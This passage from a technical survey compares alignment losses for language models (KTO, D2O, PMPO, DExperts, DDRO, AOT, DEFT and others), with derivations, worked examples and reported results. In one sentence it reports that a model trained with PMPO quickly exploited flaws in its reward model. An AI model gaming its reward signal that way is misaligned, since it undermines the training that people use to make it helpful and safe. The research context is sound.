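To turn the result into a loss, D2O takes the negative logarithm of the sigmoid, and KTO subtracts the sigmoid from 1. The table shows the effect with $\lambda_U = 1$. The weight is the factor that multiplies the push against the rejected answer, excluding $\beta$.

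| β(z₀ − r) | D2O loss | D2O weight | KTO loss | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

In the last row, the policy has become much more likely to give the rejected answer. D2O's correction is close to its maximum, while KTO's is close to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, because an answer that keeps becoming more likely during training despite its "undesirable" label may in fact be good. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. A harmful answer that has become likely under the policy would be one such example.

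Most rejected answers should become less likely during training, which puts them in the upper rows, where the two weights are close. The choice of outer function would therefore matter mainly for rejected answers that don't become less likely. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a log-sigmoid like D2O's, its GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. But that run also included desirable answers, and GSM8K tests mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about which function is better for harmful answers.

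The methods also estimate the reference point differently. Sampling from the policy is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. It uses the same average for the whole batch and replaces a negative result with zero. Matched answers would poorly represent the policy's typical behaviour because they were often chosen for being especially good or bad. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points.

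D2O averages real answers to the same prompt, but in the main experiments by Duan and colleagues, most of these answers came from the original model with added instructions. The average log-ratio of these answers is not the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. If the original model writes the samples without instructions, the average is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is at most zero, while KTO's reference point $z_0$ is at least zero. As the policy drifts, $z_0$ rises and weakens KTO's updates against rejected answers. D2O's reference point falls, which keeps its updates stronger.

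Finally, KTO and D2O handle gradients differently. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant. If gradients passed through it, the model could reduce the loss on undesirable answers by drifting from the reference model in any direction, since this raises the KL divergence. D2O does pass gradients through the probabilities of its self-samples, but these gradients average to zero when the samples come from the current policy. In that case, the only one where the two methods match, both only push against the rejected answer. When the samples come from another source, D2O also pulls towards other answers and no longer matches KTO.

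### Binary Classifier Optimization

KTO's loss has no direct link to DPO's. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that a slightly different loss for separate labels does. Let $a$ be the implicit reward of an approved answer and $b$ that of a rejected one. Multiplying out two inverse sigmoids gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b)} = (1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{b}) = 1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b} \;>\; 1 + e^{b-a} = \frac{1}{\sigma(a-b)}$$

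so $\sigma(a - b)$ is greater than $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b)$. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a bound on the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma(a - b) \;<\; -\log \sigma(a) - \log \sigma(-b)$$

The right side is the usual loss for a classifier that distinguishes approved answers from rejected ones, with the implicit reward as its score. Each term involves only one answer, so a developer can average the two terms over separate datasets without pairing approved answers with rejected ones.

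The bound can be loose. The extra terms, $e^{-a} + e^{b}$, are large if the approved answer has lost probability or the rejected one has gained it. Jung and colleagues expect these terms to shrink during training, but in DPO both answers often become less likely. For example, if $a = -1$ and $b = -3$, the DPO loss is 0.127 and the classifier loss is 1.362.

Jung and colleagues solve this by subtracting a number $\delta$ from both rewards. The difference $a - b$ stays the same, so the bound still holds, but the extra terms become $e^{-(a-\delta)} + e^{b-\delta}$. The product of these two terms doesn't depend on $\delta$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\delta = (a+b)/2$. In the example, $\delta$ is −2 and the classifier loss falls to 0.627. When answers aren't paired, they use the midpoint between the average reward of approved answers and that of rejected ones, with a moving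 average to keep it stable.

The shift tightens the bound, but it also stops the loss from depending on whether the two answers have become less likely together, which the derivation doesn't show. Without the shift, the loss in the example raises the approved answer with a weight of 0.73 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.05, because the main problem is that the approved answer has become less likely. With the shift, both weights are 0.27. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, describe this lack of control over absolute probabilities as a basic limitation of losses that contrast answers, and they link it to models that drift away from expected patterns. Removing the shift would restore some of that control but loosen the bound on the DPO loss.

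The bound also assumes that both datasets contain the same mix of prompts. Users of a chatbot that writes well but codes badly will approve mostly writing and reject mostly code. Jung and colleagues correct for this by training a small classifier to predict whether a prompt $x$ comes from the approved or rejected data. They then multiply the loss for each rejected answer by

$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid x)}{P(\text{rejected} \mid x)}$$

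If the classifier gives a coding prompt an 80% chance of coming from the rejected data, the weight is 0.25. A writing prompt with a 20% chance gets a weight of 4. This recreates the missing balance, but it looks like a bad choice for safety data, because when nearly every answer to a dangerous request is harmful, the rejections for that request have almost no influence.

In tests on two datasets with models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, the classifier loss with the shift did about as well as DPO and sometimes better. On one dataset, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain in win rate. Part of the reason may be that Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate for KTO 2 to 10 times as high as for DPO. (KTO's own tests against DPO mostly used DPO's rate, though, and KTO did well in them.)

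They also simulated feedback from real users by labelling GPT-3.5's answers as approved or rejected according to their scores. The trained model's win rate against GPT-3.5 was 12.18% with the plain classifier loss, 13.75% with the shift, 14.84% with the prompt weights and 16.16% with both. The gains are small but in the expected direction.

### Bounds from opposite sides

The classifier loss is an upper bound on the average pairwise DPO loss, so minimising it limits how large the DPO loss can be. D2O's loss gives no such guarantee because it is a lower bound on that average.

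The losses can be compared on the same data by treating D2O's self-samples as approved answers in the classifier loss. Suppose nine of ten self-samples have a reward of 1.5 and one has a reward of −4.5, while the rejected answer has a reward of −1.5. The margins are the same as in the earlier example with one badly ranked answer, where D2O's loss was 0.087 and the average pairwise loss was 0.349. With Jung and colleagues' choice of $\delta$, the classifier loss is 0.82, and more than half of it comes from the self-sample with a reward of −4.5.

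An upper bound would penalise bad rankings of self-samples more strongly, but this helps only if those samples are good. Jung and colleagues can rely on a person's approval of each answer, whereas D2O's self-samples are unlabelled, so its looser control may suit its data better.

### Preference optimisation as probabilistic inference

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called PMPO. It uses Bayes' rule to derive the distribution of the reference model's answers, given that the answer is good, and trains the policy to imitate that distribution.

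Let $p_{\text{bad}}(y)$ be the chance that people reject $y$, and let $\rho$ be the share of the reference model's answers that they reject. The distribution to imitate is

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1 - p_{\text{bad}}(y)\big)}{1 - \rho}$$

With approved answers available, a developer can sample from $q$ by keeping only those answers. With rejected answers alone, the same goal has to be written another way. Let $t$ be the distribution of the reference model's rejected answers. Since everything the reference model writes is either approved or rejected,

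$$(1 - \rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim t}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term on the right imitates all of the reference model's answers, and the second takes the rejected ones back out. The first term is also $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. Dividing by $\rho$ gives the objective for rejected answers alone:

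$$\max_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim t}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

(The paper writes the weight $\kappa$ as $\beta$, which already has another meaning in DPO.) The KL term therefore guards against drift and also contains all the information about which answers to keep. Without it, the objective is gradient ascent. When approved answers are available, they provide this information directly, and the derivation needs no KL term.

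### How strong must the pull be?

The value of $\kappa$ determines how much of the rejected behaviour survives. For a policy that can represent any distribution, the best solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\kappa\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - t(y)}{\kappa - 1}$$

as long as $\kappa$ is above 1 and no numerator is negative. If a numerator is negative, the objective has no maximum, and making that answer less likely always improves it.

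In the earlier example, a refusal, a neutral reply and harmful instructions have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and people reject only the last. The exact weight is 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the solution is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which removes the harmful instructions and preserves the ratio between the other two. At $\kappa = 4$, the solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so half of the harmful instructions' probability remains.

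The right weight differs between prompts, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one value for all of them. At $\kappa = 2$, if 90% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, training only reduces that share to 80%. Repeating the training with the new policy as the reference model reduces it to 60%, then 20%, then zero. They updated the reference model regularly in most of their experiments.

These formulas fit the experimental results well. In most tests, the researchers drew four samples at a time and labelled the worse two as rejected. The exact weight is 2 when half of the samples are rejected, and they also used this value when training on rejections alone. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, training on rejections alone worked only with weights above 1. At 1, the pull and the push have equal total weight, and below that the push is stronger.

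They found a similar threshold when they trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts with labels from a reward model. It learned from rejected answers alone when the pull was strong enough, though it learned faster from preferred and rejected answers together. The version that learned fastest was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate as judged by GPT-4 dropped partway through training. This setting is easier than training on a fixed collection of harmful texts because the model generated the answers itself.

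Rejections mattered most in a robotics task, where a policy had to learn to stack blocks from 140,000 recorded attempts. The researchers labelled actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Imitating all the attempts earned an average reward of 24, and adding the approved actions raised it only to 26. Adding the rejected actions instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers acknowledge building the dataset to make the effect strong. The unlabelled attempts also came from a training run that had ended with a skilled policy, so plenty of good behaviour remained once the rejected actions were removed.

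For language models, PMPO computes the KL term over the whole vocabulary at each position of a text sampled from the reference model. The rejected answers are such samples, so the pull toward the reference model also applies partway through a harmful answer. This gives PMPO more control at those positions than D2O, whose self-samples have little direct effect there. However, the reference model's own continuation of a harmful answer may be harmful too.

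### When every label is negative

The table compares what each method needs and what remains of it without approved answers.

| Method | Labels | What anchors the model | If every label is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Approved and rejected answers, unpaired | Approved answers; $z_0$ only changes the size of updates | Pushes against rejected answers without a pull towards others |
| Binary Classifier Optimization | Approved and rejected answers, unpaired | Approved answers | Has no bound on the DPO loss and no way to compute its two corrections |
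| PMPO | Approved answers, rejected answers or both | KL term, approved answers or both | Keeps the reference model's other answers |
| D2O | Rejected answers | Self-samples, mostly written under instructions | Works as designed |

KTO's loss can be computed from rejected answers alone, but its estimate of the reference point probably fails. KTO makes this estimate from mismatched pairs of prompts and answers, and here every answer is a rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that training can make undesirable texts less likely whatever prompt comes before them, which makes the estimate too low. If the average over these pairs falls below zero, KTO sets the estimate to zero, and the loss becomes $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta r_\theta)$. This is close to Negative Preference Optimization, with a sigmoid in place of the logarithm. Using the true KL divergence would slow the updates as the model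 drifts, but would not change their direction.

Without preferred answers or a shift, the Binary Classifier Optimization loss is exactly the negative-only loss, and a low value no longer guarantees anything about pairs. If the preferred answer has reward $a = -5$ and the rejected answer has reward $b = -4$, the rejected answer's term is only 0.018, although the DPO loss is 1.31. Using the average reward of the rejected answers as the shift would be worse, because the shift would fall along with the rewards. The weight on a typical rejected answer would then stay at about one half and never shrink, as in gradient ascent. The prompt weights would not work either, since they would all be zero.

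PMPO can learn from negative labels alone, but only if the reference model also writes acceptable answers that nobody has labelled. If people would reject everything it writes, $t$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and at $\kappa = 1$ the push away from rejected answers and the pull toward the reference model cancel. At $\kappa = 2$, the objective teaches the policy to copy the reference model, including its bad answers. The derivation also assumes that the rejected answers come from the reference model. If another model or a person wrote them, some will be so unlikely under the reference model that no practical $\kappa$ makes their numerators positive, and the objective will keep pushing their probability down without limit.

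This helps to explain why D2O with uninstructed self-samples hardly made Alpaca less harmful in the experiments by Duan and colleagues. When the original model writes those samples and $\alpha = \beta$, D2O's update has the same direction as PMPO's with $\kappa = 1$. If most of the model's answers to dangerous requests are harmful and resemble the rejected ones, the update towards the model's own answers nearly cancels the update away from the rejected ones. A larger $\kappa$ would only strengthen the update towards the model's own answers. Instructions change which answers the model moves towards, which a KL term towards the original model cannot do.

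## How do other methods compare groups or distributions of answers?

D2O processes rejected answers one at a time and never builds a model of the dispreferred distribution. Other methods represent bad answers more explicitly, for example with a separate language model, a group of samples or a table of word frequencies. Nearly all of them also need examples of good answers. The exception is a version of DExperts that learns from bad text alone. This version made a model much less toxic but had far less effect on sentiment than the full method.

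### A language model of bad text

The most literal way to represent a dispreferred distribution is to train a language model on it. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, train one model, the anti-expert, on undesirable text and another, the expert, on desirable text. The main model stays unchanged. Each time it is about to produce a token $v$, they multiply its probability $P(v)$ by a ratio from the other two models and rescale the results to sum to 1:

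$$\tilde P(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P^{+}(v)}{P^{-}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities from the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The formula has the same form as the solution of the RLHF objective, with the log of the ratio $P^{+}/P^{-}$ as the reward and $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but DExperts rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole answer.

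A developer who has only bad text to train on can use the main model as its own expert, which turns the right side into $P^{1+\alpha}/(P^{-})^{\alpha}$. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the main model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a refusal, 0.3 to a neutral reply and 0.4 to harmful instructions. An anti-expert trained on harmful answers assigns them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 2$, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the new probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

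However, dividing by small numbers is risky. If there is also a nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 under the main model and 0.00001 under the anti-expert, the formula raises it to about 65%. Liu and colleagues avoid this by first discarding all but the main model's most likely tokens, which together have a probability of 90%. A training loss on rejected answers alone has no such safeguard.

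They tested the method on GPT-2 Large. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations and counted the prompts with at least one continuation that a classifier flagged as toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

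| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25 | 0.85 |
| Expert on its own | 46.4% | 41 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 with both | 12.8% | 32 | 0.84 |

The anti-expert achieved most of the reduction in toxicity by itself, but it made the text less fluent and more repetitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker contrast. Toxic comments differ from GPT-2's usual text both in being toxic and in being online comments, and dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities removes both. Adding an expert trained on harmless comments cancels the effect of the comment style. By the same reasoning, any contrastive method should probably take its good and bad answers from similar sources.

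Bad examples alone were much less useful for controlling sentiment. GPT-2 continued neutral prompts positively 50% of the time by itself and 94% of the time with an expert and an anti-expert, each trained on about 4,000 film reviews. With only the anti-expert, which was trained on negative reviews, the rate was 61%. On prompts that normally led to negative text, GPT-2 produced positive continuations 36% of the time with both and 4% with the anti-expert alone. One possible reason is that almost any harmless continuation counts as a success against toxicity, whereas text that avoids being negative can still be neutral rather than positive.

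DExperts needs little data. When Liu and colleagues trained both models on only about 650 comments each, for about three minutes on one GPU, toxicity fell to roughly the level of the best earlier method. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose weights they could not access, cutting the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. Its main drawback is that the extra models have to run for every token the main model generates.

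### A share of the reference model's own answers

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), avoid training a separate model of bad answers. They assume that the reference model writes both the approved and the rejected answers, so its distribution is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^{+} + (1 - t)\,p^{-}$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the distribution of approved answers, $p^{-}$ is that of rejected ones, and $t$ is the share that people approve. PMPO, the method based on probabilistic inference, starts from the same split. If the policy is an estimate of $p^{+}$, whatever remains of the reference model must be an estimate of $p^{-}$:

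$$\tilde p_\theta = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}} - t\,\pi_\theta}{1 - t}$$

DDRO trains the policy to fit the approved answers and this remainder to fit the rejected ones. When $t$ is one half, the basic loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^{+}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^{-}}\big[\log\big(2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \pi_\theta(y)\big)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For other values of $t$, the method trains a classifier to distinguish approved answers from rejected ones, using the ratio $\tilde p_\theta/\pi_\theta$ as an estimate of $p^{-}/p^{+}$.

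Suppose the reference model gives a refusal, a neutral reply and harmful instructions probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and people reject only the harmful instructions. The best policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0, 1). Rejected answers alone would not lead to this policy, because the second term of the loss is at its minimum whenever the harmful answer has zero probability, even if the policy always refuses. Always refusing would imply a probability of −0.4 for refusals in the remainder, which is impossible, but this term does not penalize it. The approved answers determine where the probability removed from the harmful answer goes.

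Higuchi and Suzuki's main claim is that DDRO is *statistically consistent*, meaning that the policy converges to $p^{+}$ as the data grow. DPO lacks this guarantee if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, because more data then only improves the fit of a wrong model. DDRO makes no assumption about how people choose. Higuchi and Suzuki prove an upper bound on its expected squared error that has two parts. One falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the smaller of the number of approved answers and the number of rejected answers. The other depends on how closely the best available policy can match $p^{+}$.

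The proof requires the share $t$ to be the same for every prompt, although people will reject far more answers to dangerous questions than to harmless ones. It also requires the ratio $p^{-}/p^{+}$ to stay within fixed bounds, which rules out any answer that people always reject, such as the harmful instructions in the example. With the loss that Higuchi and Suzuki use, the bounds also rule out answers that people never reject.

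The bound also contains a factor of $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the smallest probability that $p^{+}$ gives to any answer it can produce. A 200-token answer whose tokens have an average probability of about 0.5 has a probability of roughly $10^{-60}$, so the factor is around $10^{120}$ and no dataset is large enough to make the bound informative.

Supervised fine-tuning on the approved answers is consistent in the same sense, since a sufficiently flexible model that imitates them also converges to $p^{+}$. Consistency therefore doesn't justify including rejected answers. They might help the policy learn from less data, and a comparison with supervised fine-tuning could test this.

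The loss is also hard to optimise. With $t$ at one half, the second logarithm is defined only while the policy gives a rejected answer less than twice its probability under the reference model. In a 200-token answer, making each token 0.35% more likely reaches this limit. The loss pushes down a rejected answer's probability with weight $\rho/(2 - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. This weight is 0.33 when $\rho$ is 0.5, 1 when $\rho$ is 1, and 19 when $\rho$ is 1.9. A rejected answer that becomes more likely because it resembles an approved one can therefore cause a very large update.

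This may be one source of the gradient spikes that Higuchi and Suzuki saw in early runs. To control the spikes, they apply a log-sigmoid function to the loss on each example, but their theorem doesn't cover the modified loss. Setting its derivative to zero for one answer at a time gives the wrong ratio. For example, if an answer is 0.8 times as common among rejected answers as among approved ones, the modified loss is lowest at a ratio of 0.5. If the true ratio is 0.5 or less, the loss is lowest at zero. The modified loss therefore tends to exaggerate differences between good and bad answers.

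DDRO performed well on models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. It matched or beat KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization on four of five benchmarks, while KTO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval. When Higuchi and Suzuki split preference pairs into separate answers, DDRO did about as well as DPO or slightly better, even without the information about which answers were paired. The theory requires the answers to come from the reference models, but the tests used answers from versions of UltraFeedback instead. The benchmarks measured general ability and helpfulness, and none directly tested how the models handled harmful requests.

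*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) attributes DDRO's instability to its ratio, which often diverges. In the example, the ratio is infinite for the harmful instructions. The paper proposes dividing $p^{+}$ by a mixture of $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ instead. If $p^{+}$ makes up a share $w$ of the mixture, the new ratio cannot exceed $1/w$. With equal shares, it is 2 for the refusal and the neutral reply, and 0 for the harmful instructions. According to the paper, this method is also consistent and has much tighter convergence guarantees.

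### Groups of samples on both sides

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* uses groups of samples to represent distributions. It focuses mainly on qualities that no single answer has. If a user asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 7, but a model that nearly always answers 7 is doing something wrong.

The multi-sample version of DPO averages the implicit rewards in a preferred group and in a rejected group, then applies the log-sigmoid to the difference. This is the fully distributional loss from the comparison with DPO, whereas D2O averages only the self-samples. The derivation of multi-sample DPO treats a group as one long answer whose probability is the product of the answers' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of theirs. The researchers divide this sum by the group size so that larger groups don't get larger rewards.

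A group's reward is therefore the average of its members' rewards, with no bonus for variety. The method can still make outputs more varied, because it raises the probability of answers that are more common in preferred groups than in rejected ones. Like other contrastive losses, it doesn't control where the removed probability goes. In the test with random numbers, Llama 3 8B began giving numbers outside the requested range, so the researchers added ordinary training on the preferred groups. With this addition, the multi-sample versions of DPO and IPO produced a more even spread of numbers than the ordinary versions on 80% and 95% of the prompts, respectively.

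They also used the method to reduce stereotypes in images of people in different occupations. They measured the chance that two random images of an occupation show people of different genders, which is about 0.5 when the genders are balanced. This chance rose from 0.11 in the original image model to 0.28 with DPO and 0.35 with groups of six. Supervised fine-tuning reached 0.32, so imitating balanced images achieved most of the improvement.

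The log-sigmoid loss is curved, so a small batch overestimates it on average, as the comparison with DPO showed. The table shows how large this error is for two true margins when the batch average is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The squared loss is the one used in IPO, with a target margin of 5.

| True margin | Batch averages | True log-sigmoid loss | Average estimate | True squared loss | Average estimate |
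|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or 4 | 0.127 | 0.356 | 9 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 or 8 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 1 | 5 |

The log-sigmoid's error depends on the true margin, which nobody knows during training, but the squared loss has an error of 4 in both rows. This is the variance of the batch average, so the researchers can subtract it. Without this correction, training would also push the rewards within each group closer together, because that lowers the variance.

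The strongest argument for comparing groups of answers is that it makes wrong labels less likely. In one experiment, every answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was labelled preferred and every answer from the 8-billion-parameter version rejected. Some of these labels are wrong for individual answers, but a group from the better model is more likely to have the higher average quality. Suppose the better model wins 60% of single comparisons, and the quality of each model's answers is normally distributed with the same variance. The better model then has the higher average in 71% of comparisons between groups of five answers and in 80% between groups of 11.

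D2O gets little of this benefit because it compares 11 self-samples with just one rejected answer, so the noise in that answer remains. Under the same assumptions, its comparison is right only 63% of the time.

The experiments fit this explanation. With the original labels, groups of two or three did better than single answers. Having GPT-4o judge which group was better removed most of the noise, and the researchers then found no advantage for groups. Groups should therefore help most when labels come from a general rule, such as "the larger model is better", and least when someone has judged the actual answers.

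Larger groups also take more computation per step. To test whether this cancels the benefit, *Multi-Preference Optimization* compares its group method with DPO on Mistral 7B, giving both the same training time. The group method was ahead at every checkpoint.

### Sorted rewards

An average can hide a few very low rewards. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, compare the whole range of rewards instead. Their method, Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), aims for *first-order stochastic dominance*. One distribution of rewards dominates another if its quantiles are at least as high at every level:

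$$Q_{+}(p) \ge Q_{-}(p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The quantile $Q(p)$ is the reward that a share $p$ of the answers score at or below. At $p = 0.5$, for example, the condition compares the medians.

When there are equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, AOT checks for dominance by sorting each group by implicit reward, then comparing the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. For example, if the preferred answers have rewards of 2, −3, 4 and 1, and the rejected ones have 0, 1, −2 and −1, AOT compares −3 with −2, 1 with −1, 2 with 0, and 4 with 1. The loss in the table is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and the weight determines how strongly training pushes the two answers apart.

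| Position | Preferred | Rejected | Difference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Highest | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The preferred answers have a reward 1.5 higher on average, but they don't dominate the rejected answers because their lowest reward is below the lowest rejected reward. The pair with these two lowest rewards gets about 72% of the total weight. A loss that averaged each group's rewards first would give every answer the same weight, 0.18.

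Sorting connects AOT to optimal transport because it pairs the two lists with the smallest total loss, for any convex loss. Pairing −3 with 1 and 4 with −2 instead would give a total loss of 4.02 for the two pairs, compared with 1.36 for the sorted pairs. AOT also falls between two losses from the earlier comparison. In the example, averaging first gives 0.201, AOT gives 0.404, and the average over all 16 possible pairs is 0.767. Jensen's inequality explains the first gap, and the second follows because the smallest loss from any pairing can't exceed the average across pairings.

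AOT sorts implicit rewards. A low implicit reward means that the policy has become less likely to give an answer, not that the answer is bad. Dominance in these rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that people would find the policy's worst answers acceptable, so AOT may not solve the problem of rare disasters. If AOT used D2O's self-samples as preferred answers, it would focus on those the policy had become less likely to give, including any harmful ones.

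The version for unpaired data also compares answers to different prompts, so the constant $\log Z(x)$ generally doesn't cancel as it does in DPO. A second version, for paired data, avoids this by calculating how much more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one in each pair. It then requires every quantile of these values to be higher under the policy than under the reference model.

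Melnyk and colleagues prove that, if rewards are bounded, the expected violation of dominance approaches its lowest achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound on the excess takes four times as much data. If some policy achieves dominance and the loss is zero at every quantile where dominance holds, the expected violation approaches zero.

The researchers trained Merlinite-7B, a variant of Mistral 7B, on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 17.1 to 24.9 with KTO, 27.4 with DPO and 27.7 with IPO. AOT reached 29.9 with paired data and 31.3 with unpaired data. Differences on six other benchmarks were mostly small, and KTO scored higher than both versions of AOT on school mathematics. Larger batches improved AOT's results, as expected for a method that estimates quantiles from each batch, but memory limited them to 35 samples per GPU.

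### Word frequencies

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, reduce each distribution to a table of token frequencies. They count how often every token appears in the preferred and the rejected answers, convert the counts to frequencies and subtract:

$$D(v) = \text{frequency of } v \text{ in preferred answers} - \text{frequency of } v \text{ in rejected answers}$$

Tokens that are equally common in both, such as "the", cancel out. To compute the *distribution reward* for an answer, DEFT multiplies each token's $D(v)$ by the log of the probability that the model gives this token, averaged over all positions in the answer, and adds up the results. DEFT then selects the 5% of the training data with the lowest reward, which Zhu and colleagues expect to be the most informative about preferences. It also adds the reward to the loss of another method, such as DPO.

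Subtracting token frequencies takes very little compute, but it discards word order. "I can help you" and "I can't help you" have nearly the same token counts, although one may comply with a harmful request and the other refuse it. Subtraction also gives common words more influence than rare ones. A word whose frequency rises from 0.1% to 0.6% in rejected answers counts the same as one that rises from 3.0% to 3.5%, though the first is a much clearer sign of a bad answer. DExperts uses a ratio that would distinguish these cases, and its probabilities depend on the preceding text.

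The reward also has no upper limit. Because the values of $D(v)$ add up to zero, the terms that normalise the model's probabilities cancel, and the reward becomes a weighted sum of logits. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the same however far the model has moved, so, like gradient ascent, it keeps pushing in the same direction. Only the other part of the loss or the end of training can stop it.

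Zhu and colleagues tested DEFT with Llama 3 8B on the HH dataset. On a version with an added ChatGPT answer for each prompt, DEFT raised DPO's overall reward score from 70.61 to 72.67. The helpfulness score rose from 69.27 to 73.12, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.23 to 71.45, which is a poor result for a method meant to capture what people reject. Selecting data reduced the training time from almost 49 hours to just over three.

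Most of the improvement seems to come from the data selection. DPO on the selected data scored 72.41 without the added reward, so the selection accounts for 1.80 of the 2.06 points. Zhu and colleagues ran the same test with Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), which learns from ranked lists of answers. PRO with only the distribution reward added has exactly the same scores as plain PRO, which suggests a copying error. DEFT also raised DPO's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 5.55 to 7.53, but raised PRO's only from 5.27 to 5.54. Zhu and colleagues averaged three rounds of judging for each model, which reduces noise from the judge but not from training.

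### Learning a target distribution

Another approach is to define a target distribution for the policy and treat people's choices as evidence about it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) separates how to construct the target from how to approximate it. The methods above construct it differently. DDRO's target is the set of the reference model's answers that people approve, while D2O's theory uses the best policy under the RLHF objective.

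*Beyond RLHF* (2025) starts from an ideal model $\pi^*$ and assumes that people prefer the answers it would give more often:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)}\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly a difference in probability affects the choice. If the ideal model is ten times as likely to give $a$ as $b$, people choose $a$ 91% of the time when $\gamma$ is 1, and 76% of the time when it is 0.5. This is a Bradley-Terry model with $\gamma \log \pi^*$ as the reward. A rejected answer is the one that lost a comparison, so the method doesn't need a separate distribution of bad answers.

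The researchers derive three objectives from this assumption. The simplest, preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE), puts $\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$ inside the log-sigmoid and adds a KL penalty. Unlike DPO, it scores the policy's actual probabilities. In the earlier example, DPO's margin was positive even though the policy gave the preferred answer a probability of 0.012 and the rejected one 0.018. PMLE's margin for the same pair is −0.20 with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the loss still treats the pair as wrongly ordered.

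Preference distillation uses a reward model to predict how often one answer beats another, and trains the policy to match these predictions. The remaining objective, based on the reverse KL divergence, is the RLHF objective with a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] + \gamma\, H(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

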